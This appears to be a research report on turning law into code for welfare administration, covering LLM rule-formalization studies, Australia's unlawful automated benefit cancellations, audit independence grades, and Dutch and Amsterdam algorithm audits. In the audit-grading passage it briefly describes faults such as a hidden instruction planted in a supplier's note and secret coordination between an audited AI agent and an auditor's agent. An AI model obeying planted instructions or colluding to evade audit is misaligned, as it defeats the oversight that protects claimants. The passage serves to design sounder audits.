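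*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an Australian experiment on how far trained people agree when they code law. Three legally trained research assistants separately coded the same sections of the Copyright Act. They chose identical terms at most 10 per cent of the time and wrote no identical rules. Counting terms and rules that matched in meaning raised agreement to about 50 per cent for terms but only 3 per cent for rules. The following week, the three agreed on a shared vocabulary before they coded different sections separately, and the experimenters' measure of similarity rose from about 4 to 58 per cent. The shared vocabulary may not explain the whole increase, because the first week's sections, which were exceptions for "fair dealing", were probably harder to code.

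Two programs can look different and still decide every case alike, so comparing their decisions is more informative than comparing their structure. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions. They then used a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts that satisfy a logical formula, to list the cases in which two trees gave different answers. Trees that shared most of their structure still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement, a question that also divides legal commentators. Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions for their complexity, so an ordinary income limit should cause less disagreement. They also relied on a language model to match concepts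 between trees, and its errors could have produced false disagreements.

The experiments closest to benefits administration come from the Digital Benefits Network and the Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes their tests of models on US food aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In one test, GPT-4o filled in a template of food-aid rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Using only its training data, it got none of the income or asset limits right. With passages from the states' manuals, it got nearly everything right, with exceptions such as deductions in Pennsylvania. The Georgia passages lacked the rule on how long an award lasts, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of flagging the missing rule.

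The same researchers asked GPT-4o to write a program that decides whether a food-aid applicant in Georgia must register for work. The results were incorrect with a short prompt and partly correct with a detailed one. When they split the task into steps, the final program did not run. These tests used a 2024 model and one small rule, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. A program that runs can still be wrong. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), all of Claude's programs for a logic solver were valid, but they misclassified 25.5 per cent of the legal test cases.

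Other results are more encouraging. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o translated 13 US state data breach laws into code that nearly always compiled and preserved most of the details the researchers looked for. The study's scores measure how well the code kept the structure of the text, which is easier than deciding cases correctly. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggests that, as models improve, "entire legal systems could be distilled into programmatic logic".

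The best evidence on that prediction comes from South Korea, where listed companies state in their annual reports whether they legally count as small or medium-sized. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program for the legal definition and compared it with 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies. Bae also had four language models write programs from different selections of the law. The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced these results:

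| Law given to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Exactly the relevant provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |

When given the right provisions, the model reproduced Bae's reading almost perfectly, but it matched the companies' statements no better than Bae's program did (89.1 per cent). Supplying those provisions appears to raise the model's score by 5.0 percentage points when it is graded against Bae's reading, but by only 2.4 points when it is graded against the companies' statements. An agency that grades its code against its own lawyers' answers may likewise overestimate how well the code works.

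The remaining 11 per cent does not measure how often the law was misread, because some companies may have misjudged their own status and Bae's program left out the tests of who owns a company. That omission seemed to explain about a third of a sample of disagreements. The overall agreement rate also overstates how reliable the program is near the revenue limit, because most companies are far from it. Among companies with revenue within 20 per cent of the limit, agreement fell to 76.8 per cent. Coding mistakes likewise matter most for claimants close to an income limit.

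Bae's study also shows how easily a coder can miss a change in the law. Korea introduced new size limits in 2015, but a transitional clause outside the main text of the statute let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Including the clause raised the program's agreement with the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83 to 86 per cent to between 89 and 90 per cent. Even a coder who found the clause would have had to decide whether companies that were still too large in April 2018 got a further three years' grace. Bae thought they did not, and the companies' statements supported that reading in 130 of the 189 cases where it mattered, but no court or ministry has settled the question. A benefits agency would face the same difficulty if a new law lowered the income limit but protected existing claimants for a year.

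### When "must" became "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an example of an agency leaving its software unchanged after an amendment. The framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises people on income support who fail to do required tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia makes the payments. Someone who collects five demerits enters a "penalty zone" if two reviews find them capable of meeting the requirements. They lose one week's payment for the first failure in the zone and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they have to wait four weeks and reapply.

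Under the original law, the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment in force from 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may", so after rejecting an excuse, an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment but attended later that day.

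The software stayed the same and still cancelled a payment automatically when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider the new question either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the cancellations were unlawful. Most of the people affected would have had little to fall back on, since the usual payment was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, below one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult (A$978).

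An external check would not have helped if it had applied the old law:

```
Allow(c)  if  Cancels(c) and PersistentFailures(c) and not ReasonableExcuse(c)
```

All 964 cancellations would have passed. The facts could have been true and the log complete, and the rule would have been an accurate translation of the statute as it stood in March 2022.

Services Australia questioned the change before it became law. In April 2021, DEWR sent it a draft of the bill and described the change from "must" to "may" as adding flexibility, with no intended change to processes. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing practice and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia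 raised the matter again.

Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment did. They later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", but at the time nobody considered the legal implications for automated cancellations.

Quality checks missed the error for more than a year because, like the software, they were built on the assumption that the coded rules matched the law. DEWR tested the system against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not be satisfied that these tests also compared it with the law. Services Australia did look for decisions without legal support, but it took for granted that the automated step was lawful. DEWR also had earlier reasons to distrust the system. It had known since 2020 about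 a fault that kept people in the penalty zone too long, and it found a similar one in 2021. Together these faults affected 1,165 people, and the repairs caused a new fault that imposed 99 wrongful penalties.

External lawyers advising DEWR on another matter raised the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing it. It did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought it knew enough to do so by March 2024, which seems right and arguably lenient. A pause would have caused little disruption, since the system was cancelling only about eight people's payments a week, and each of those people could lose a month's income.

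The 2022 Act also required the department's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility, but DEWR never put one in place. It drafted a framework in 2022 and 2023, then deferred it after the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme of automated welfare debts, so that it would fit with wider government reforms. The draft required quality assurance for automated processes, which the Ombudsman thought could have reduced the risk of the error. But DEWR already had plenty of quality assurance, so the framework would have had to require testing against the statute itself.

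Some of this has since changed. For DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte examined the software against the department's policies and business rules, and could not vouch for the decisions the software produced. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), in December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers, who will have to consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before they reduce or cancel a payment. In August 2026 the department's secretary, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations under the amended section would not resume until those safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027. The two agencies have also agreed on a protocol for their roles in drafting laws.

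DEWR reports that two other parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026: cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse work. The Digital Protections Framework went to public consultation in September 2026 and was still a draft in late October, more than four years after Parliament required it.

### Two applicants with identical files

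Updating the code would have solved only part of the Australian problem, because "may" has no threshold to program and the amended section does not list what an official should consider. Words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "hardship" are also open-textured, meaning that they have some clear cases and many that nobody settled in advance.

Suppose the benefits agency must not suspend a payment if doing so would cause undue hardship. The tenant and a neighbour have identical records: wages of €1,300 against a limit of €1,200, rent of €700, savings of €400, and a completed hardship assessment. The neighbour's parents live nearby and will cover the rent. The tenant has no family, and the landlord will go to court as soon as the rent is late. A sensible official could suspend the neighbour's payment and continue the tenant's.

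A structural rule can't do that. It depends only on the recorded fields, so it returns the same verdict for both people. Allowing the suspension causes the tenant undue hardship, while blocking it lets the neighbour keep money that the law doesn't protect. The agency could distinguish these two people by adding a field for whether relatives can help, but the next pair might differ only in that one of them is caring for a dying parent. Fields for common hardships are worth having, but they can't cover every circumstance that might matter. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that some ambiguity in law is necessary because it lets officials and courts fit the law to individual cases.

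Fixed rules have advantages over discretion. Officials with discretion can treat similar people differently because of mood, workload or prejudice, and claimants can't easily predict their decisions. A legislature may reasonably prefer a consistent rule, even if it is sometimes harsh, as Australia's did when it wrote "must". But once the legislature has written "may", the agency can't restore the old rule just because it is easier to program.

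A language model, unlike a structural rule, can read the tenant's letter and weigh the threat of eviction, but the lawfulness of the suspension then depends on the agent again. It may also depend on whether the law requires a person to make the decision. In guidance quoted in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman notes that Australian courts have not clearly decided whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

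Bae studied German hospital regulation, under which hospitals generally need a minimum number of cases to be entitled to perform certain procedures. Insurers also have to judge whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's forecast. Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share still entitled rose from 34 to 64 per cent over the four years studied. A program that compared only the number of cases with the minimum would have refused all of these sites.

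### Six hundred valid suspensions

Indirect discrimination occurs, roughly, when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. For example, the rule about six months of unemployment may disadvantage women on maternity leave. In Australia, advocacy groups had warned since the framework began that automation would probably hit the most vulnerable job seekers hardest.

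Suppose the benefits agency asks 10,000 claimants for a document and suspends anyone who doesn't reply within ten days. The check confirms that the agency sent the request and that ten days have passed.

| Group | Claimants asked | Suspended for a late reply | Suspensions that passed the check | Share suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 9,000 | 450 | 450 | 5% |
| Disabled | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 15% |

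All 600 suspensions followed the rule, but disabled claimants were three times as likely to lose their payments. Some may have needed help to read the request, and others may have been in hospital.

No single file shows this difference, which appears only when someone compares the two groups. The file of a disabled claimant who replied on day 12 would contain the same entries if the agency had suspended only 5 per cent of disabled claimants, so an examiner with only that file can't tell what the actual rate was. Changing the recorded disability and rerunning the case wouldn't help either, because the rule never uses that field.

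A check that kept running totals could detect the gap but would be a poor way to close it. If it blocked further suspensions of disabled claimants after the fiftieth, the fiftieth person to reply late would lose the payment and the fifty-first would keep it, even though their files were identical. It would be better for the check to alert the agency, which could extend the deadline or telephone people before suspending them. Whether the rule is unlawful also depends on why the agency needs a reply within ten days and whether a gentler rule would work as well.

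### Partial remedies

The agency could code a rule that sends every suspension to an official, who would decide whether it would cause undue hardship. If the agency suspends 50,000 payments a year, that means 200 cases every working day. At half an hour each, they would take about 14 full-time officials, which a large agency could afford. Sending only the cases in which a claimant mentions hardship would be cheaper, but it would miss people who don't know that hardship matters. Officials may also review a case without considering hardship. In Australia, officials looked at every case before the software cancelled the payment, but they considered only whether there was a reasonable excuse.

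Attaching each rule to its legal source and an expiry date would help against outdated code. The Australian rule might have carried this record:

```
Rule    Allow(c) if Cancels(c) and PersistentFailures(c) and not ReasonableExcuse(c)
Source  Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, section 42AF(2)
Valid   until Parliament amends the section, and for 12 months at most
Then    Escalate(c)
```

On 8 April 2022, the rule would have lapsed and every proposed cancellation would have gone to an official until someone approved a new version. But DEWR believed the amendment changed nothing in practice, so its staff might have renewed the old rule the same morning. Before a rule is renewed, a lawyer should therefore have to compare the code with the new text and sign a written reason for renewing it. This check would still miss a court ruling that changed what the section meant without changing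 its words.

Dates can also be harder to code than they look. Bae notes that the US tax authority publishes each year's figures in the preceding autumn, so software that picks the latest document may apply next year's figures. In a test, using the previous year's law changed the tax on half of the synthetic returns by at least 1 per cent. The record for each rule should therefore include the period whose facts the rule covers, as well as the date the rule took effect.

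Testing coded rules on past cases can reveal errors in translating law into code before they affect anyone, provided the past decisions were right. If DEWR had tested its code on the cancellations since April 2022, the results would have matched perfectly, because the same code had made those cancellations. Tribunal rulings are a more independent test, but they cover only people who appealed, and a new law has no rulings.

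An agency can partly fill that gap by having several teams or models code a new rule separately, using a solver to find the cases on which they differ, as Vernie and Grabmair did, and asking a lawyer to settle those cases. A team that saw only the amended Australian section, without DEWR's assurance that nothing had changed, would have had to decide how to code "may". However, the solver will not detect a mistake that every team makes.

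Monitoring outcomes by group is the only one of these measures that would reveal the gap in the table. It requires data on disability, which the agency may not hold and many claimants would prefer not to give. It also works poorly for small groups. If 20 claimants in a town use wheelchairs and three of them lose their payments, the rate is 15 per cent. But even if the true rate were 5 per cent, three or more would lose their payments by chance about 8 per cent of the time. In the larger example, the agency can be confident that something is wrong, because at the other group's rate only 50 disabled claimants would have lost their payments instead of 150. It still can't tell which 100 suspensions were extra, so it would have to reopen all 150 to find the people who needed more time.

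## Who audits administrative AI, with what access and by what standard

Before the agency can reopen any files, someone has to notice the gap between disabled and other claimants. An audit can find it if the object examined, the standard, the evidence and the examiner all suit the question. Here, a team from the national audit office could examine last year's suspensions for late replies, using the log and the disability records as evidence and equality law as the standard. The standard matters as much as the evidence, because the same team would find nothing wrong if it judged the suspensions by the agency's ten-day rule, which all 600 followed.

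Monitoring is the operator's continuous watch on a running system, and it produces alerts rather than a finding. Certification formally states that a system or organisation meets a standard, usually for a fixed period, and it often rests on an audit. An appeal starts with one person's complaint and can change the decision about that person. An audit can cover people who never complained, but the auditor usually can't refund their money.

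### Processes, outcomes and single cases

A process audit examines how an organisation builds and runs a system, including who approves changes and who tests them. Suppose former employees of the benefits agency can still log in and change the income limit. If none has done so, every decision may be correct and no group worse off, so only a process audit would reveal the weakness.

An outcome audit compares results across groups, so it would find the disability gap. Single files don't reveal that gap, and a process audit could miss it if the agency had properly approved and tested the ten-day rule.

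A case audit reopens individual decisions and checks them against outside facts, such as a payslip. It can find a stranger's earnings in a tenant's file even when the agency's procedures are in order and the error is too small to visibly change any group's average.

Dutch criminal records show what a case audit can add to a count of errors. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a May 2026 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), discusses 867 known criminal cases recorded under the wrong name. The service that keeps the records analysed these cases and found that in 3 of the 19 most serious, a category that covers murder, terrorism and sexual offences, the sentence had not been carried out. The total alone could not have revealed which offenders had escaped punishment. An innocent person named in such a record may also be unable to get a certificate of good conduct.

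### What examiners can see

An examiner who has only documents can establish what the agency meant to do, who approved it, and whether anyone assessed the risks. A commitment in a manual to consider hardship is weak evidence that the agent does so.

An auditor who can query the system can test how it behaves, for instance by entering invented claimants whose files differ in one respect. These tests can reveal a fault that the agency never wrote down, but only if the auditor thinks to test for it.

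An examiner can use logs to see what happened to real people and compare groups, as far as the agency recorded the right fields. To test alternatives, the examiner needs the system itself, including the code, the model and the settings. The examiner can then change one fact, rerun the case, and trace a fault to a particular rule or data source. Finding out both who was harmed and why generally requires the logs and the system together.

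Agencies can lack the access they need to check their own software. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs. The office could not independently verify that the assessments were correct, although errors could lead to discrimination.

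Privacy law can also keep outsiders from seeing the data. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, the city supplied the code but could not legally share individual applicants' records. The reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. This was a sensible compromise, but the reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. An audit office or court could reduce the need for that trust by sending someone to watch the tests run.

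### Grading an audit's independence

Access is of limited use if the examiner has reasons to overlook faults or can see only what the agency's own technology shows. Guidance usually treats independence as something an auditor has or lacks. The British government's September 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks, for example, asks for testers "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose to grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

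| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited agent | What the evidence withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model version, tools and hosting | Nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Changes by the agent (the provider's logs) |
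| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited body pays | Different supplier, model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Later changes by the operator or provider (signed records with outside witnesses) |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data | Fabrication too (records from hardware that proves which code made them) |

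The technology scale applies to any AI the auditor uses, since a second agent built on the same model may miss the same errors as the first. A person who redoes a check by hand shares none of the listed components.

The protocol has seven steps. Auditors list the agents and their tools, map who pays and instructs whom, and trace the technology on both sides. They then grade every record the opinion depends on and test the agent's behaviour. A named person, never an AI, signs the opinion, and the published report includes the three grades. If a supplier won't disclose its components, the technology grade can't exceed 1.

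An audit's overall grade is the lowest grade it receives for any of its protections. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one protection. An audit would therefore get a 0 overall if a regulator's auditor ran the agency's own model on the agent's own account of its work.

Even strong evidence can be incomplete, because a hash of half a page is still valid. A company that applied the protocol to its own records of web pages had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have captured only part of each page. In 74 of these cases, the capture stopped exactly at the software's size limit. The tenant's letter could be incomplete in the same way if the log kept only its first page and the job's end date was on the second. The protocol therefore also requires each important record to indicate whether the capture was complete, what population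 it came from, and what it left out.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the protocol by calculation rather than on working systems. They imagined an agent that checks a company's purchases and considered four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditor's agent. They assumed that the agent misses 10 per cent of faults and that 90 per cent of those misses would also defeat a second agent from the same model family. The second agent catches 9.9 per cent of what the first missed. If an internal team reports 60 per cent of what its agent catches, the audit reveals 5.9 per cent of the faults the first agent missed (0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 0.059).

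That figure covers the two faults that leave a trace in the provider's logs. The table gives the chance of detecting whichever of the four faults the audit handles worst:

| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
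| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, separate technology, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, hardware-backed records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

Most of these percentages depend on numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. With other plausible choices, the 5.9 per cent figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7. The model also leaves out the burden of false alarms and whatever a human team would find by its own testing, and the second omission means it probably underestimates a diligent internal audit. The zeros are more robust, because if an operator can rewrite the log without leaving a trace, no auditor who relies on that log will discover the change, no matter who appointed the auditor.

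The table also shows why a single grade is risky. The internal team with separate technology gets a lower grade than the proposed high-risk minimum, but in the worst case it detects more than an auditor who just meets that minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, call their minimums placeholders, and want auditors to publish all three grades. For now, the scales are more useful for deciding what to ask an auditor than for setting a pass mark.

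### What audit offices have found

National audit offices have strong control over their audits because the agencies they examine don't hire them. The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined algorithms for longer than most. In 2021 it developed basic requirements for algorithms with government bodies, because the government had none, and in 2022 it applied them to nine algorithms in use. It chose algorithms that had a large effect on people, carried high risks and came from different parts of government. They ranged from simple ones, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address, to ones that partly made decisions, for instance on housing benefit.

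The Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine government algorithms it audited met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). These three assessed drivers' medical fitness, matched fines to number plates and checked benefit payments. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff could access the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked a crime-forecasting system for bias. Because the Court looked for risky cases, the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

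The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The responsible state secretary promised action, but the Court found the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, including 120 in regular use. Around half lacked a proper risk assessment, and only 5 per cent were in the public register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Court's yearly audit of ministries covers three algorithms, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse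 Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that pace, the Court would need 40 years to examine each of the 120 systems in regular use once.

One of the Algemene Rekenkamer's 2026 subjects was iTrechter, police software that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. Officers decide which matches to follow up. The auditors tested the software against 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a prosecutor approves every search profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had never done the legally required data-protection assessment and had been trying for five years to replace the ageing software.

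The motorway team that the auditors studied also didn't record what its hits led to, so nobody could say how many hits officers had acted on or how many of those had produced a result. The auditors judged the process favourably overall but couldn't audit its outcomes. In answers to parliament, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, and that about half of the profiles examined did not explicitly justify the personal data they used. I would give those gaps more weight than the auditors did in their overall verdict, because the drivers whom officers wrongly stop are the people most likely to be harmed.

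British auditors are starting similar work. In *The NAO's AI Strategy*, the National Audit Office promises independent assurance over how public bodies use AI. Its May 2026 guide gives those bodies' audit committees questions to ask, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. Auditors first have to know which systems exist. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that the government's transparency website held 125 records of algorithms, up from 33 a year earlier, but that the responsible department had admitted to a parliamentary committee that some expected cases were missing.

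### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than most agencies in auditing its own system, Smart Check, the model that Lighthouse Reports examined. Smart Check scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and sent those with a score above 0.56 to investigators. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications, and avoid bias. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so an investigation was a burden on the applicant even if it found nothing.

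The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It left out nationality and gender, but other characteristics can stand in for them. How biased the model was depended on the measure, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original version show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
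| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures conflict because the share of applicants who merited investigation differed between the groups in the data. The figures imply that it was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. A model could still equalise the last two measures, but only by catching a larger share of the faulty applications from Dutch people than from others, which would be unequal in another way. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it considers a trade-off between those two measures mathematically inevitable at differing rates.

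The city chose the second row as its standard, so that mistaken investigations would fall equally on every group. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

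To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applications that had merited investigation if they came from people with a Western nationality, and less if they came from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and faulty applications. The gap almost disappeared on the earlier applications.

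In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right ones. One reason for the extra flags may be that over half of its training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags. The new bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, because a trial of this size leaves few wrongly flagged people in each group.

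The project's manager wanted another year of testing but could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs stopped the pilot, later saying that such bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city then went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. A former Smart Check data scientist objected that going back was also a choice. The objection is fair, because the city should hold its caseworkers to the same standard as the model.

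### Required audits and false reassurance

Amsterdam tested its model thoroughly, but other agencies have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias. A legal duty seems to help. German officials told Schmitz and colleagues that well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Still, the Dutch police skipped a compulsory assessment, and by July 2025 the Dutch justice ministry had given security approval to only 12 per cent of the systems it classed as high-risk.

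Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred private employers from using automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the law's definition of independence concerns only who the auditor is. An auditor with no ties to an employer could therefore count as independent while relying on records the employer could have altered. They suggest adding minimum grades for technology and evidence. This would make audits more trustworthy, but it would not make a reluctant employer commission one. For that, the city needs a list of employers that use such tools and officials who check it.

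Some critics think audits can make matters worse by lending respectability to a bad system. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check, thought the city had used every recommended tool and still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. The city's data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the system. The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, wanted the city to drop it. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. A bias test can't answer that objection, because it measures only who bears the mistakes of scoring, not whether the scoring should happen.

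The public register gives the critics some support. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use. It still says the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot had contradicted both claims two years earlier.

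Defenders of audits reply that mandatory access and published standards make this kind of cover harder to maintain. Smart Check partly supports this. Outsiders with access to the code and test results found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not checked. Critics could also dispute the city's definition of fairness because the city had published it. But Amsterdam gave that access voluntarily, while Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. A right of access would therefore matter most where an agency has something to hide.

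A published standard can still omit the important question of whether a system works on real cases. Smart Check's developers relied on the Court of Audit's own framework, but the model failed in a pilot on live applications. An agency should therefore have to repeat the audit on real decisions soon after launch and publish the result beside the original approval. Amsterdam would then have had to publish the pilot's failure beside its claim of equal treatment.

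## Sampling, human review and repeated error when decisions run to millions

Auditors can usually review only some of an agency's real decisions. The fictional benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing them all would take 250,000 hours, or the work of about 140 full-time officials for a year. A smaller team has to rely on samples, and a sample can easily miss a fault that harms a hundred people.

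### How many files to open

Suppose a fault in the agent makes 100 of the year's one million decisions wrong, and examiners open 2,000 files at random. If *p* is the share of decisions with the fault and *n* is the number of files opened, each file is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Here *p* is 0.0001 and 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the examiners have only about an 18 per cent chance of opening any of the 100 files.

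If a proportion *p* of files contain an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* files includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which requires a sample of ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) files, or about 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small. If the error affects one file in 10,000, the agency would have to open about 30,000 files, which would take 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

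| Wrong decisions per 1,000,000 | Chance that 2,000 files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 300 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 3,000 | 750 |
| 100 | 18% | 30,000 | 7,500 |

The formula assumes that examiners could draw the same file twice, which makes little difference for samples of this size. A more serious problem is that examiners may miss the fault in a file they open. If they recognise it only half the time, they need twice as many files. They may also fail to notice that several errors share a cause. A sample of 30,000 would contain about three files with this fault and, if 1 per cent of all decisions are wrong for other reasons, about 300 other mistakes.

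The required sample depends on the share of decisions the fault affects, not on the total number of decisions. If the agency made 10,000,000 decisions and the fault affected 1,000 of them, 30,000 files would still be enough. As the number of decisions grows, examiners can therefore find a fault that affects a fixed share of people by reviewing a smaller share of the files. But if the fault still affected only 100 people, they would need nearly 300,000 files.

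### Choosing where to look

Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups and draws a separate sample from each. Suppose all 100 wrong decisions concern tenants in temporary jobs, who account for 5,000 of the agency's decisions, so the fault affects 2 per cent of that group. If the agency makes these tenants one of 20 groups and reads 100 files from each, its chance of finding the fault rises from 18 to 87 per cent, though it still reads only 2,000 files in total.

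This works only if the agency chooses the right groups. If it had divided its files by region and the fault was spread evenly across the country, the chance would be back to about 18 per cent. Taking 100 files from every group also overrepresents the small groups, so the agency has to weight the results before it reports an overall error rate.

Risk-based sampling selects the decisions that seem most likely to be wrong, such as those in which a claimant's letter contradicts the wage register. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026) uses past reviews of US food aid (SNAP) to model which cases have payment errors. An agency could use such a model to direct its examiners, but the model learns from errors that reviewers have already found, so it may give a low score to a case with a new kind of fault. *Beyond accuracy* (2026),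 a paper on checking AI in public services, argues that human oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

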